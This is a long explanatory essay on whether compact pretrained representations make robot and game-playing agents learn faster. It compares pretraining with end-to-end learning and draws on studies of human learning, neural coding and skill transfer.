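In *Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization*, Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) transfer nearly all of a pretrained agent to new tasks, including the weights of the encoder, the predictor of the next latent state, the reward predictor, the value function and the policy. The agent learned 70 simulated tasks from recordings, then adapted to 10 new ones with 40,000 interactions on each. A short trainable vector identifies the current task for the shared networks. Fine-tuning skips the usual warm-up with random actions and updates all the networks on the new task's data.

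The policy is a diffusion model, which starts from a random sequence of actions and refines it in several steps. The world model provides the training signal. For each noisy sequence it rolls out 512 candidate sequences, three steps ahead by default, and estimates the return $\tilde G$ of each. The training target is an average of the candidates with weights proportional to

$$e^{\tilde G/\kappa}$$

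where $\kappa$ is 0.5, so a candidate with a predicted return one point higher counts about 7.4 times as much. A penalty on actions that are rare in the recordings keeps the policy where the value function is reliable. When it acts, the agent samples from the policy and does not search.

Cheng and colleagues found that the pretrained agent did much better than one trained from scratch with the same 40,000 interactions. *TD-MPC2* (2023) tested the idea earlier, using a world-model agent that plans before each action. After 20,000 steps, a version with 19 million weights, pretrained on 70 tasks and fine-tuned on 10 others, scored about twice as high on the new tasks as an agent trained from scratch.

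The agents in the 70-task experiments read short lists of physical measurements instead of images, so these results don't bear on visual perception. The agents reuse knowledge of how bodies move and respond. The new tasks also come from the same two benchmarks as the old ones and often share their robots, which makes transfer easier than it would be between a kitchen arm and a car. The benefit shrinks when the tasks are less alike. One of the ten new tasks, in which a one-legged figure has to hop, went poorly, and Cheng and colleagues attribute this to its data being far from those of the other tasks. The count of 40,000 interactions also leaves out the recordings of the 70 earlier tasks, which are worth collecting only if enough similar tasks follow.

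## The case for learning features within the task

An engineer who pretrains an encoder has to choose its data and training objective before knowing every task it will serve. Researchers who prefer to learn features within the task see this as the main weakness of pretraining. They train their agents end to end, using one error signal to adjust every weight between the camera and the motors. The signal comes from either reward or the gap between the agent's action and a demonstrator's, so the agent learns features that increase reward or narrow that gap.

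### What the code leaves out

Suppose an agent needs a fact $S$ about the world, such as the position of a peg. The camera turns the scene into an image $X$, the encoder turns the image into a code $Z$, and the policy picks an action $A$ from the code alone:

$$S \to X \to Z \to A$$

The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, applies to any such chain:

$$I(S;A) \le I(S;Z) \le I(S;X)$$

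Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Processing can lose information about the peg but can't add any. If the code doesn't show where the peg is, no policy that reads only the code can work it out, however large it is or however long it trains. The same limit applies inside a policy network where each layer reads only the one before it. For this reason, *D2RL* (2020) proposes feeding the original input to the later layers again.

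A robot might have one try at pushing a peg into a hole. Its camera takes a grey image of 64×64 pixels, 4,096 in all, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The peg has a brightness of 0.1 and the table 0.9. Two things vary between attempts. The peg starts in one of two positions one pixel apart, while the hole stays put, and the room is slightly brighter or dimmer than average, which raises or lowers every pixel's brightness by 0.1. The peg is ten pixels tall in the image, so moving it sideways by one pixel changes ten pixels along each side, or about 0.5% of the image.

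Now an engineer trains an autoencoder to rebuild these images from a one-bit code. The bit can record only one of the two facts, so the decoder has to fill in the average for the other.

| What the bit records | What the decoder has to average | Squared error per image |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of the room | Position of the peg | 20 × 0.4² = 3.2 |
| Position of the peg | Brightness of the room | 4,096 × 0.1² = 41.0 |

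Training minimises the error, so the bit records the brightness. A policy that reads this bit has to guess where the peg is and succeeds half the time, whether it learns from ten demonstrations or ten million. With ten possible positions, it would succeed one time in ten. An encoder trained on the insertion itself would use the bit to record the peg's position, because the brightness never changes the right action.

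Real codes hold far more than one bit, but real scenes also vary in far more ways. *Dreaming* (Okada and Taniguchi, 2020) calls the resulting failure "object vanishing". In one of its simulated tasks, which is close to the example, a robot has to insert a millimetre-sized connector into a tight socket. An early version of Dreamer, which learned by reconstructing images, scored 169. The same agent without a decoder, trained instead to tell the codes of different frames apart, scored 629. Both scores varied widely between runs, but the second agent also scored higher on the other four tasks with small or thin objects.

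A low average error can hide this problem, as it did with the Pong models that lost the ball. Large but irrelevant parts of the image cause trouble too. In *Contrastive World Models* (2026), natural video playing behind a simulated robot dominated Dreamer's reconstruction error, and the agent made little progress. Ha and Schmidhuber noticed that their driving agent's encoder had failed to reproduce road tiles that mattered to the task. They suggested also training the encoder to help predict reward, but warned that it might then need retraining for each new task.

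However, the inequality applies equally to an encoder that learns from reward, and such an encoder can also fail to learn what matters if the signal is weak. On the connector task, two agents that learned their features from reward and altered images scored 183 and 367, while the agent without a decoder scored 629. Yarats and colleagues trained two encoders on the running cheetah, one from reward alone and one that also rebuilt the images. A linear formula recovered the cheetah's physical state much more easily from the second encoder's code than from the first's. The inequality matters most for a small code that an engineer freezes before knowing the task. It is not an argument against a code large enough to keep nearly everything, such as DINO-WM's roughly 77,000 numbers per frame.

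Experiments with pretrained encoders show a similar pattern. In *Efficient Sensorimotor Learning for Open-world Robot Manipulation* (2025), a robot policy did best with a 14 MB encoder trained on the task's demonstrations. Frozen features from a network pretrained to find objects did worse, and fine-tuning that network, which has about 200 MB of weights, almost closed the gap. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026), a small policy succeeded in 77.2% of simulated tasks with a frozen pretrained encoder, 78.1% with an encoder trained from scratch, and 97.0% with a fine-tuned pretrained one. The fine-tuned result supports training features on the task, but starting from pretrained weights.

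### A stronger baseline

Parisi et al. and Nair et al. had both found that pretrained encoders beat learning from scratch. In *On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control*, Hansen, Yuan et al. (2022) argued that such comparisons need a strong agent trained from scratch, and built one. Aravind Rajeswaran worked on all three papers.

Hansen and colleagues' agent has an encoder of only four to six convolutional layers and trains on randomly shifted images. They compared it with three frozen encoders: R3M, MVP and PVR, the multi-layer MoCo encoder from Parisi and colleagues. The tests covered 17 tasks in four domains, with imitation learning and two kinds of reinforcement learning. To avoid favouring their own method, they used the original experimental set-ups and left the settings unchanged. The table gives the imitation results, and its last column takes the best frozen encoder for each task,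 which favours pretraining.

| Task | From scratch, plain images | From scratch, shifted images | Best of three frozen encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand: turn a pen | 22.0% | 74.8% | 81.3% |
| Robot hand: move a ball | 16.9% | 51.4% | 47.5% |
| Spin an object with a finger (score) | 648 | 661 | 699 |
| Reach a target (score) | 261 | 657 | 615 |
| Run, cheetah-like figure (score) | 470 | 449 | 558 |
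| Stand, two-legged figure (score) | 699 | 876 | 818 |
| Walk, two-legged figure (score) | 699 | 792 | 788 |
| Physical robot: reach | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Physical robot: pick up | 25% | 55% | 35% |

The from-scratch agent did better on five of the nine tasks and the best frozen encoder on four, mostly by small margins. Without the shifts, the from-scratch agent would have lost on all nine. Most of the earlier advantage of pretraining on these tasks therefore came from comparing it with an agent that didn't use shifts, which take little compute.

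In a common version of that trick, the algorithm adds a border of 4 pixels around an 84×84 frame by repeating the edge pixels, then cuts out an 84×84 window at one of 9 × 9 = 81 positions, chosen at random. The network therefore trains on up to 81 slightly shifted copies of each frame, all with the same correct action. A network that has memorised which exact pixels go with which action makes errors on most of the copies, so training favours features that follow an object around the image. Contrastive pretraining with random crops teaches much the same invariance, so shifting supplies part of what pretraining offers without any outside images. Shifting also leaves the peg task solvable, because the peg and the hole move together.

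Hansen and colleagues also tested the claim that frozen features reduce the number of demonstrations an agent needs. Agents with frozen encoders did slightly better than the from-scratch agent with 10 demonstrations per task, but slightly worse with 100. Every agent did much worse with fewer demonstrations, which suggested to the researchers that learning the policy was a bigger bottleneck than learning visual features. That weakens the third step of the case for compact representations, which is that a small policy needs little data once perception is solved.

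Frozen encoders did save computing time during training, because the features of every frame can be computed once and stored. A training step on the robot-hand tasks took 0.003 seconds instead of 0.263. But the small from-scratch encoder was faster when the trained agent acted.

The best results on the robot-hand tasks came from fine-tuning pretrained features on the task. Frozen R3M averaged 64.0% and the from-scratch agent 63.1%. Fine-tuning R3M raised its score to 80.5% with shifted images but lowered it to 55.5% with ordinary ones. Fine-tuning lowered the score of MVP, which has a different type of network, with both kinds of image. Hansen and colleagues expected pretrained features to matter more as benchmarks improved, because most of these have simple images that barely change between training and testing.

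### Changes nobody anticipated

Shifting an image teaches an agent nothing about colour or lighting. An engineer has to add other alterations for those, and each works best for changes that resemble it. Hansen and colleagues trained imitation agents on unaltered scenes and tested them in scenes with random colours or with a moving video in the background. Agents trained with random colour changes scored 53.1 out of 100 on random colours and 33.0 on video backgrounds. Agents trained on frames blended with unrelated pictures scored 39.3 and 46.6. Both beat the best frozen encoder, which scored 37.2 and 9.2, but the engineer would have had to know which change to expect in order to choose the better one.

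Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026), in *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, trained agents to find a named object in simulated houses. They then changed the wall, floor and ceiling materials, the lighting and the sky, but kept the floor plan and object positions the same. Agents trained from scratch succeeded in 52% of attempts, with or without random changes of brightness, contrast and colour during training. These adjustments do not mimic a new material, such as tile in place of wood. An agent with a frozen DINOv2 encoder succeeded in 72% of attempts, but agents with two other frozen encoders succeeded in only 47% and 35%.

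Another approach, *SegDAC* (Brown and Berseth, 2025), uses no augmentation. It divides each frame into objects with frozen pretrained networks and trains a policy from reward on one code per object. It beat earlier methods for handling visual changes, most of which depend on augmentation, by 15% on mild changes and 88% on the hardest. It learned about as quickly as DrQ-v2, an agent trained from scratch that relies on random shifts.

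### Scale instead of structure

Another argument for end-to-end learning comes from the history of the field. Sutton (2019) observed in *The Bitter Lesson* that computation keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it eventually overtake methods that rely on human knowledge. In chess, massive search beat programs that encoded human understanding. The same happened in Go some twenty years later, and speech recognition and computer vision went through similar changes. In each field, according to Sutton, built-in knowledge helped at first but later held back progress. He advised researchers to build in only general methods that can discover ideas about space, objects or symmetries, rather than the ideas themselves.

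Much of the work on compact representations builds in human guesses about what matters, such as a code of fixed length, a Gaussian target or an extra penalty for losing the Pong ball. Sutton's argument against building in human knowledge also applies to random shifts, which encode a symmetry that a person noticed. Training an encoder on a million hours of video is a way of using more computation, which he favours. His argument counts more clearly against small, hand-designed codes than against reusing pretrained encoders.

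Robotics companies have taken the argument furthest. Generalist writes in *beyond world models* (2026) that "if you have enough data and compute, training from scratch always wins". About 99% of the weights in its robot model GEN-1 started from random values instead of from a model trained on web images and text. Generalist calls this vision-language pretraining a crutch for a time when robot data were scarce. Xiaomi (2026) trained a model on 100,000 hours of recorded manipulation and found that the error in its predicted actions fell steadily as the data and the model grew. Kyle Vedder, a robotics researcher, predicts in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that the field will follow language models, with large-scale imitation first and reinforcement learning afterwards.

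These companies mean something different by "from scratch" than Hansen and colleagues did. GEN-1 learned from half a million hours of recordings of people wearing sensing devices, then from about an hour of robot data for each task. Generalist's *GEN-1* compares it with the company's previous model, GEN-0, and with a copy of GEN-0 that had no pretraining at all:

| Task | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
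|---|---|---|---|
| Service a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Fold a box | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Pack a phone | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The first column, for learning features within the task, has by far the worst results. GEN-1 is evidence for learning perception and action together at great scale, then reusing the result. Its successor needs even less task data. According to Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, the model succeeded in 59% of attempts at simple, short tasks after a single demonstration, without changing its weights. Ten training steps on five minutes of data raised that to 83% and changed the weights by less than 0.15%, so nearly all of its features came from pretraining.

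Most other large robot policies start from models pretrained on web data. He and Xu say that every industry system released since 2025 does so, though GEN-1 is an exception. They also describe evidence that end-to-end training can damage such a model. In one case, training on actions overwrote the links between images and words until the model could no longer describe the scene. In another, researchers stopped the action error from changing the pretrained part but kept training that part on images and text, and the robot learned faster and generalised better.

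The other obstacle is data. Sutton's argument rests on the falling price of computation, which does little to make robot recordings cheaper. Potter (2026) notes in *How to Train Your Robot* that the biggest AI models train on tens of trillions of tokens, and robotics has no comparable stock of recorded actions. Vedder describes the field as "science rich and data poor". Generalist's half a million hours amount to about 57 years of continuous recording, which few laboratories could collect. To get round the shortage, Vedder proposes copying real scenes into conventional physics simulators and letting robots practise there, so that cheaper computation would also make experience cheaper.

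## How far the comparison with people carries

Advocates of learned world models often point out that robotics is short of data, yet people pick up new physical skills with little practice. This contrast supports their case only if people learn quickly because they have a compact model of the world, acquired mostly by observation.

### The mental model, the batter and the toddler

Ha and Schmidhuber open their paper with a remark by Jay Forrester, the engineer who founded system dynamics, the computer simulation of companies, cities and economies. Forrester wrote in 1971 that nobody carries a whole government or country in their head, only "selected concepts, and relationships between them". Ha and Schmidhuber take this as a description of how the brain handles a flood of sensory information. Forrester, however, was arguing for computer simulation, because he thought mental models were vague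 and people were bad at working out their consequences. His remark supports the idea that people use simplified models, but not that those models predict well.

Ha and Schmidhuber's other example is a baseball batter. A ball thrown at 100 miles an hour reaches the batter in about 0.4 seconds, and the swing takes up much of that time, so the batter has to anticipate, committing to a swing before seeing where the ball will end up. Visual signals reach the brain within about a tenth of a second, so Ha and Schmidhuber overstate the constraint when they write that the batter has less time than the signals need. In their account, professionals act on an internal model's prediction without consciously imagining alternatives, much as their driving controller uses the predictive network's memory without planning.

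The batter shows how fast a trained person can act, but a professional has faced many thousands of pitches, so the example is not evidence that people learn from little experience. Skilled timing also does not always require a model of the ball's flight. McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser (1995), in *How Baseball Outfielders Determine Where to Run to Catch Fly Balls*, found that fielders run along a path that keeps the ball moving in a straight line from their point of view. A fielder who does this reaches the place where the ball lands without having to predict it.

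LeCun's example of the toddler matters more here because it is about learning. He told Meta AI that humans and animals gain enormous amounts of background knowledge through observation and "an incomprehensibly small amount of interactions", with no particular task in view. He suggested that this knowledge may be the basis of common sense. In lecture slides from April 2026, he adds that any ten-year-old can clear a dinner table and fill the dishwasher without being taught, and that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that, at a conference in Paris three months later, he argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

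### How quickly people learn a new game

Video games allow a direct comparison, because a person and a machine can play the same game from the beginning. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) chose Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes while avoiding birds and bears. DQN, the best-known game-playing agent of the time, played for 924 hours and reached less than 10% of the score of a professional who had played for about two hours. An improved version eventually reached 83% of the professional's score, but only 19% after 116 hours and below 3.5% after two hours; random play reaches about 1.5%.

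Two of the researchers then tried the game themselves. Each watched about two minutes of expert play on YouTube. The professional had averaged 4,335 points. One researcher scored 3,520 after about 5 minutes of play and 7,810 after 15, and the other scored 4,060 after about 5 minutes and 6,710 after no more than 20. They describe the test as informal, and two people who study human learning are not a representative sample.

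In a larger study, *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) recruited 127 people online to play one of four Atari games for at least 15 minutes. None had played their game before, and the instructions mentioned only the arrow keys and the space bar. People beat random play within the first minute, and in three of the four games some reached the professional's level within 15 minutes. Within a few minutes, people in all four games passed the score that a stronger successor to DQN had reached after 115 hours. The researchers call that comparison unfair, because a person arrives with a working visual system and the agent has to learn one.

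The best agents on Atari 100K now match or beat the average human score after two hours of play. This does not show that they learn as quickly as people in the first few minutes or adapt as flexibly. Lake and colleagues list new goals that a Frostbite player could adopt at once, such as getting the lowest possible score or beating a friend by a small margin. An agent that has learned only which action leads to the most points would have to learn again.

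The largest comparison is by Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*. They collected play from 300 people on 90 simple games with several levels each, and measured learning efficiency as

$$\kappa = \frac{c}{n} \times \frac{c}{s}$$

Here $c$ is how many levels the player wins, $n$ is how many the game has, and $s$ is how many steps the player needs. Someone who finishes all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps scores 1 × 5/1,000 = 0.005. People usually finished within about 1,000 steps. DDQN, the agent in the comparison, lagged far behind them:

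| DDQN's efficiency compared with people's | Games out of 90 |
|---|---|
| More than 100 times lower | 67 |
| More than 1,000 times lower | 45 |
| More than 10,000 times lower | 22 |

Part of the reason is that an agent like DDQN is still pressing buttons at random during its first 1,000 steps, and most people have finished by then. Many of these games give a reward only after a sequence such as fetching a key and then reaching a door, which random presses almost never produce. The agents are also old and were not designed to learn quickly, so the table is better evidence of the value of whatever people bring to a game than of what the best machines of 2026 can do.

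### What people know before they start

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured the value of that knowledge by preventing players from using it. They built a game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, picks up a key and reaches a door. They then redrew it in several ways without changing its rules or the shortest route to the door. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

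| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Places visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders work in an unfamiliar way | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Meaning hidden: objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Affordances hidden: empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Meaning reversed: the monster looks like a coin, the key like a spike | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
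| Affordances and similarity hidden: no two platforms look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Meaning and objects hidden: decoy blocks cover every platform | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All of the above visual knowledge hidden | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

An affordance is what an object lets a person do with it, such as stand on it or climb it. Rotating the game by 90 degrees, so that things fell sideways, raised the time to about 3 minutes, and so did reversing the arrow keys.

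Specific facts, such as that keys open doors, mattered less than the general expectations that anything distinct from the background is worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike. When players could recognise the key and the door, nearly everyone went to the key first. When plain blocks replaced them, only 42 of 120 did.

To check whether the redrawn versions were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues gave a smaller game of the same type to a reinforcement learning agent that seeks out surprising events. The agent did about equally well when they hid meaning, objects or affordances. Hiding similarity nearly doubled the number of actions it needed. They attribute this to its convolutional network, which responds to the same pattern in the same way wherever it appears, and so has one of the human expectations built in.

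The experiment also leaves much of the human advantage unexplained. People without any of the visual knowledge in the table took about 20 minutes, about 11 times longer than usual. That is roughly 60,000 key presses, at the rate of about 3,000 per minute seen in a pilot game. The agent needed about 4 million on an easier game, over 60 times as many. The human players still understood gravity and the controls, and many said they finished only by memorising the layout. Both action counts make performance look better than it was, since many people gave up on the hardest version and the agent's average covers only the runs that succeeded.

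Tsividis and colleagues' 2017 study seems to contradict the finding on meaning. They blurred the birds, fish, crabs and clams in Frostbite, and players did no worse. First-game scores averaged 417 with the blur and 356 without it, a difference well within the margin of error. But the researchers left the water, ice floes and igloo recognisable. Recognising a bird is also little help in Frostbite, because birds there push the player backwards, which real birds can't do. In the game by Dubey and colleagues, real-world meanings were accurate clues. Outside knowledge speeds up learning to the extent that it matches the task.

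Prior knowledge can also do harm. Dubey and colleagues made a small game with a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in the empty space. All 30 people assumed the princess was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### A prior is not a short code

Cognitive scientists call such knowledge a prior: expectations about which explanations are likely, held before any evidence from the task. In Bayesian terms, a learner weighs each possible explanation $\theta$ of what it has observed by

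$$p(\theta \mid \text{data}) \propto p(\text{data} \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)$$

where $p(\theta)$ is the prior. If the prior gives the true explanation a probability $p$, the data have to supply roughly $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of evidence to single it out. The learner needs little data when $p$ is large, however many explanations it could consider in principle.

Tsividis and colleagues (2021) built EMPA, a program that learns games using human-like priors. EMPA assumes that a game consists of objects in classes, that contact between objects has effects such as pushing, destroying or picking up, and that some condition ends the game. It then infers the rules. Even with only ten classes of object, it has to choose among more than $3.6 \times 10^{37}$ possible games. Identifying the right one takes about 125 bits of information if all are equally likely. A prior that gave the true game a chance of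 one in a thousand would reduce this to about 10 bits.

Neither figure is a number of dimensions. A rule such as "the player picks up keys" applies to any number of keys, anywhere on the screen, so the size of EMPA's scene description varies with the number of objects. The savings come from the form of the rules. An encoder may embody a good prior about objects or none at all, whether it outputs 192 numbers or 77,000.

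EMPA came within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the 90 games. It reads a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels, so perception is already solved, as the third step of the case for compact representations assumes. Even with this input, EMPA failed badly on the games that need a long sequence of steps when the researchers replaced its purposeful exploration with random exploration. Removing the rules of thumb that guide its planning caused more failures. To the extent that EMPA resembles a person, people learn quickly partly because of what they decide to try.

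### How many dimensions the brain uses

Neuroscientists can also measure how compact the brain's codes are. They record many neurons at once, treat the activity at each moment as a point with one coordinate per neuron, and count the directions in which the points vary, as one would for an encoder's output.

Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2018), in *Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors*, recorded neurons in the motor cortex, which controls movement, while monkeys performed several wrist and reaching tasks. About a dozen directions in the space of neural activity described most of the activity in each task, and those directions were similar across tasks. This resembles a compact code that an agent reuses.

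*Neural constraints on learning* (Sadtler, Quick and colleagues, 2014) tested whether a low-dimensional neural code affects learning. Monkeys moved a cursor through a device that read roughly ten directions of neural activity. When the researchers changed how activity moved the cursor, the monkeys adapted within hours if the new mapping could use their existing activity patterns, and much less well if it required new ones. This is probably the closest neuroscience comes to direct evidence that a low-dimensional code speeds up learning, though the same code also made some skills hard to acquire.

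Vision looks different. Stringer and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, recorded about 10,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex of awake mice that were looking at 2,800 natural images. They showed each image at least twice, so that they could separate the response to the image from other activity. When they ranked the directions by variance, the $n$th had a variance proportional to $1/n$. A little arithmetic shows what this implies, taking 2,800 directions in all and two possible rates of decline:

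| Variance of the $n$th direction | Share held by the first 10 | Directions needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to $1/n$ | 34% | about 1,830 |
| Proportional to $1/n^2$ | 94% | 12 |

With the $1/n$ law, no small set of directions captures the code, and each further stretch of weak directions adds a noticeable amount. Stringer and colleagues also proved a limit. If an animal sees images that vary in $d$ ways, the variances have to fall faster than

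$$n^{-(1+2/d)}$$

for the code to be smooth, meaning that a tiny change in the image causes only a tiny change in the activity. Natural images vary in very many ways, so the limit is close to $1/n$. On this reading, the mouse's visual cortex uses nearly as many dimensions as it can without becoming oversensitive to small changes.

Other researchers have questioned both the measurement and the explanation. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025) used new methods for separating signal from noise in mouse data and found that the weaker directions fall off faster than $1/n$, which gives a substantially lower-dimensional code. This matters because, as the table shows, the count depends mostly on the weak directions, which are the hardest to measure. Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*,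 accept the $1/n$ law but not the reason given for it. They prove that large populations of neurons stay reliable even when the code isn't smooth, and explain the law as the best trade-off between energy use and information.

Results from primates tend to show many dimensions. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found that the eigenspectrum in monkeys declines at close to $1/n$, though from only 166 neurons. In brain scans of people looking at natural scenes, *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* found a steady power law across nearly four orders of magnitude of dimensions, with much of the structure shared across people. This fits poorly with a theory that the same paper describes, in which the visual system reduces the number of dimensions stage by stage until a small set drives behaviour.

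The design of an experiment limits how many dimensions of neural activity it can reveal, whether the count is high or low. According to *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, the measured dimension in the mouse data rose with the number of pictures, from about 30 for sets of 32 pictures to about 1,000 for 2,800. Thirty-two average responses can't vary in more than 31 directions, whatever the brain can do. A monkey that makes only a few kinds of reach also produces little variety in neural activity, so some of the simplicity of motor cortex may come from the laboratory task.

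If the contrast holds, the brain has a wide code for seeing and a narrow one for moving. The most similar systems in this field would be those with a large general encoder and a small policy on top, such as V-JEPA 2 or DINO-WM with a policy added. This arrangement gives little support to the idea that the visual code itself should be short.

### What carries over from one skill to another

The case for a reusable representation depends on transfer, which psychologists have studied in people for more than a century. In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function upon the Efficiency of Other Functions* (1901), Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth trained people on tasks such as estimating the areas of rectangles, then tested them on other shapes and sizes. Practice helped much less on the new tasks than on the old ones. They concluded that improvement spreads only where two tasks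 have identical elements. For example, learning to add helps with multiplication because multiplying involves adding.

Later research largely supports them. Psychologists distinguish near transfer, between similar tasks, from far transfer, between tasks with little in common. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reviewed studies of chess lessons, music lessons and memory training. People improved at what they practised and at closely related tasks. Gains in general ability or school performance were small, and they shrank towards zero when the comparison group also did something engaging.

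People can fail to transfer knowledge they already have. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy healthy tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Only about one person in ten found it unaided. About three in ten found it after reading a story in which a general divides his army and sends it along several roads to a fortress, and roughly three quarters did once the experimenters hinted that the story might help. Many readers of the story had the abstract idea available but didn't notice that it applied. A representation that contains the right information is therefore not enough if the agent can't tell when to use it.

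LeCun's example of the young driver is a case of near transfer. A 17-year-old has already judged the speed of cars as a pedestrian, steered a bicycle and watched other people drive, so driving shares many elements with what the learner has done before. By the same reasoning, pretrained encoders should help on tasks that resemble their training and help little on others, which fits R3M's good results on manipulation and poor results on navigation.

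A defender of general representations can reply that the shared elements may be basic. Almost every visual task involves objects that persist and things that fall, and the game experiments suggest that such general knowledge is the most valuable part. This is a good reply, but it makes the theory of identical elements hard to test unless someone lists the elements before measuring the transfer. It also shifts the argument from small codes to broad knowledge.

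### Childhood and evolution as pretraining

The obvious objection to the toddler is that a toddler has already had a great deal of experience. LeCun supplies the figures himself. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in the first four years, and he puts the optic nerves at 2 million fibres carrying about one byte a second each:

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

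By his count, a large language model trains on about $0.9 \times 10^{14}$ bytes of text. He uses this comparison to argue for learning from sensory data, and the argument is fair. But the comparison also means that a child has had an enormous amount of training before its few interactions with a new toy. At the same rate, a 17-year-old has had about 68,000 waking hours, and 20 hours of driving lessons add 0.03% to that. Byte counts also exaggerate the child's advantage over the language model, because what the child sees at one moment mostly repeats what it saw the moment before.

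Some machines have now had more hours of experience than people. V-JEPA 2 trained on over 60 times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake, but grasped a box in only a quarter of its trials, which suggests that hours of watching are not enough to reproduce what a four-year-old can do with their hands. GEN-1 learned from about seven times as many hours as the young driver has been awake, and then needed roughly an hour of robot data per task. This suggests that the human pattern of long general experience followed by short practice can work in machines.

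People may inherit something that agents lack. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) accept the objection from evolution, writing that no animal starts from a randomly connected brain. They describe learning on two timescales. Evolution sets up the learner, with an entire life counting as a single data point, and the learner then adapts during its life.

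Evolution can't have worked like ordinary pretraining, though. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, or 0.75 gigabytes, while the brain has something like $10^{14}$ connections, so the genome has no room for a list of their strengths. Anthony Zador made this argument in 2019 and called it the genomic bottleneck. Evolution can pass on a layout, rules for learning and a sequence of development. Dupoux and colleagues give an example that advocates of compact codes might like. Newborns see blurrily and move their muscles in linked groups, so they begin with simplified versions of seeing and moving that become more complex later.

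A different objection is that people learn to perceive because they need to recognise their parents, understand speech, find food and avoid falling. These needs may shape perception much as reward shapes an encoder that an agent trains within a task. Dupoux and colleagues describe how six-month-old infants can tell both human and monkey faces apart, but by nine months have specialised in human ones. Infants also get worse at distinguishing the sounds of foreign languages between 6 and 12 months. A task-driven account would predict these losses, but so would an account based on exposure alone, since infants see many more human faces than monkey faces. Dupoux and colleagues attribute the losses to learning the statistics of what the infant observes.

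Experiments on animals give some support to each side, since animals can evidently learn a good deal without reward, but watching without acting leaves gaps. Tolman and Honzik (1930) let rats wander through a maze for ten days without food at the end. When food appeared, the rats almost immediately made as few errors as rats that had found food there all along, so they had already learned the layout. In *Movement-produced stimulation in the development of visually guided behavior*, Held and Hein (1963) harnessed pairs of kittens so that one walked and its movement carried the other around in a basket. Both saw much the same things, but only the one that walked learned to place its paws properly and to avoid a steep drop. Encoders trained on other people's videos are like the carried kitten, which may partly explain V-JEPA 2's difficulty with grasping.

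People also learn much of what they know from each other. In Dupoux and colleagues' example, a toddler with a new toy may try things at random, copy another child, follow an adult's instructions, or imagine what the toy could do. A 2017 study by Tsividis and colleagues measured the effect of learning from others in the game Frostbite. People who read the manual scored 1,848 on their first game, those who watched a video of someone else's game scored 1,144, and those who did neither scored 356. Either form of help was equivalent to about five minutes of play. LeCun's "small amount of interactions" doesn't count the interactions that other people have had and passed on.

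### What survives, and how to test it

The comparison with people supports two of the claims made for compact representations. Long experience without a particular goal makes related tasks easier to learn later, and an agent that already perceives objects can learn a new game in minutes if it also explores and plans well. The human evidence does not show that this efficiency comes from a compact representation, and the visual cortex gives some reason to doubt that it does.

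A suitable measurement, proposed by Dupoux and colleagues, is the number of trials that people and machines need to learn a new video game. To make the comparison fair, the machine would first train on roughly 16,000 hours of first-person video, with records of the wearer's movements, and would get the same manual as the human players. Both would then play the original game and the redrawn versions by Dubey and colleagues. If the machine relies on human-like expectations, the changes that slow people most should also slow it most, so hiding objects should slow it more than hiding their meanings.

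To test whether compactness itself reduces the number of trials needed, the engineer would also narrow the machine's representation step by step, as Todorov and Sabatelli did for agents that learned from reward, while keeping the earlier training the same. If compactness is the cause, the machine should learn new games in fewer trials as its representation narrows, until the representation loses information that the games require. If the number of trials stays flat and then rises, the reduction came from the earlier training.

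## Whether a good representation guarantees cheap learning

Such an experiment would show whether a compact representation reduces the number of trials one agent needs on one set of games. Theorists study the assumptions under which a good representation guarantees that learning needs little data. The third step in the case for compact representations is that a small policy on top of a good representation needs little data. This holds for learners that only predict, but learners that act can need exponentially more data unless the representation meets further conditions.

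### Shared features in supervised learning

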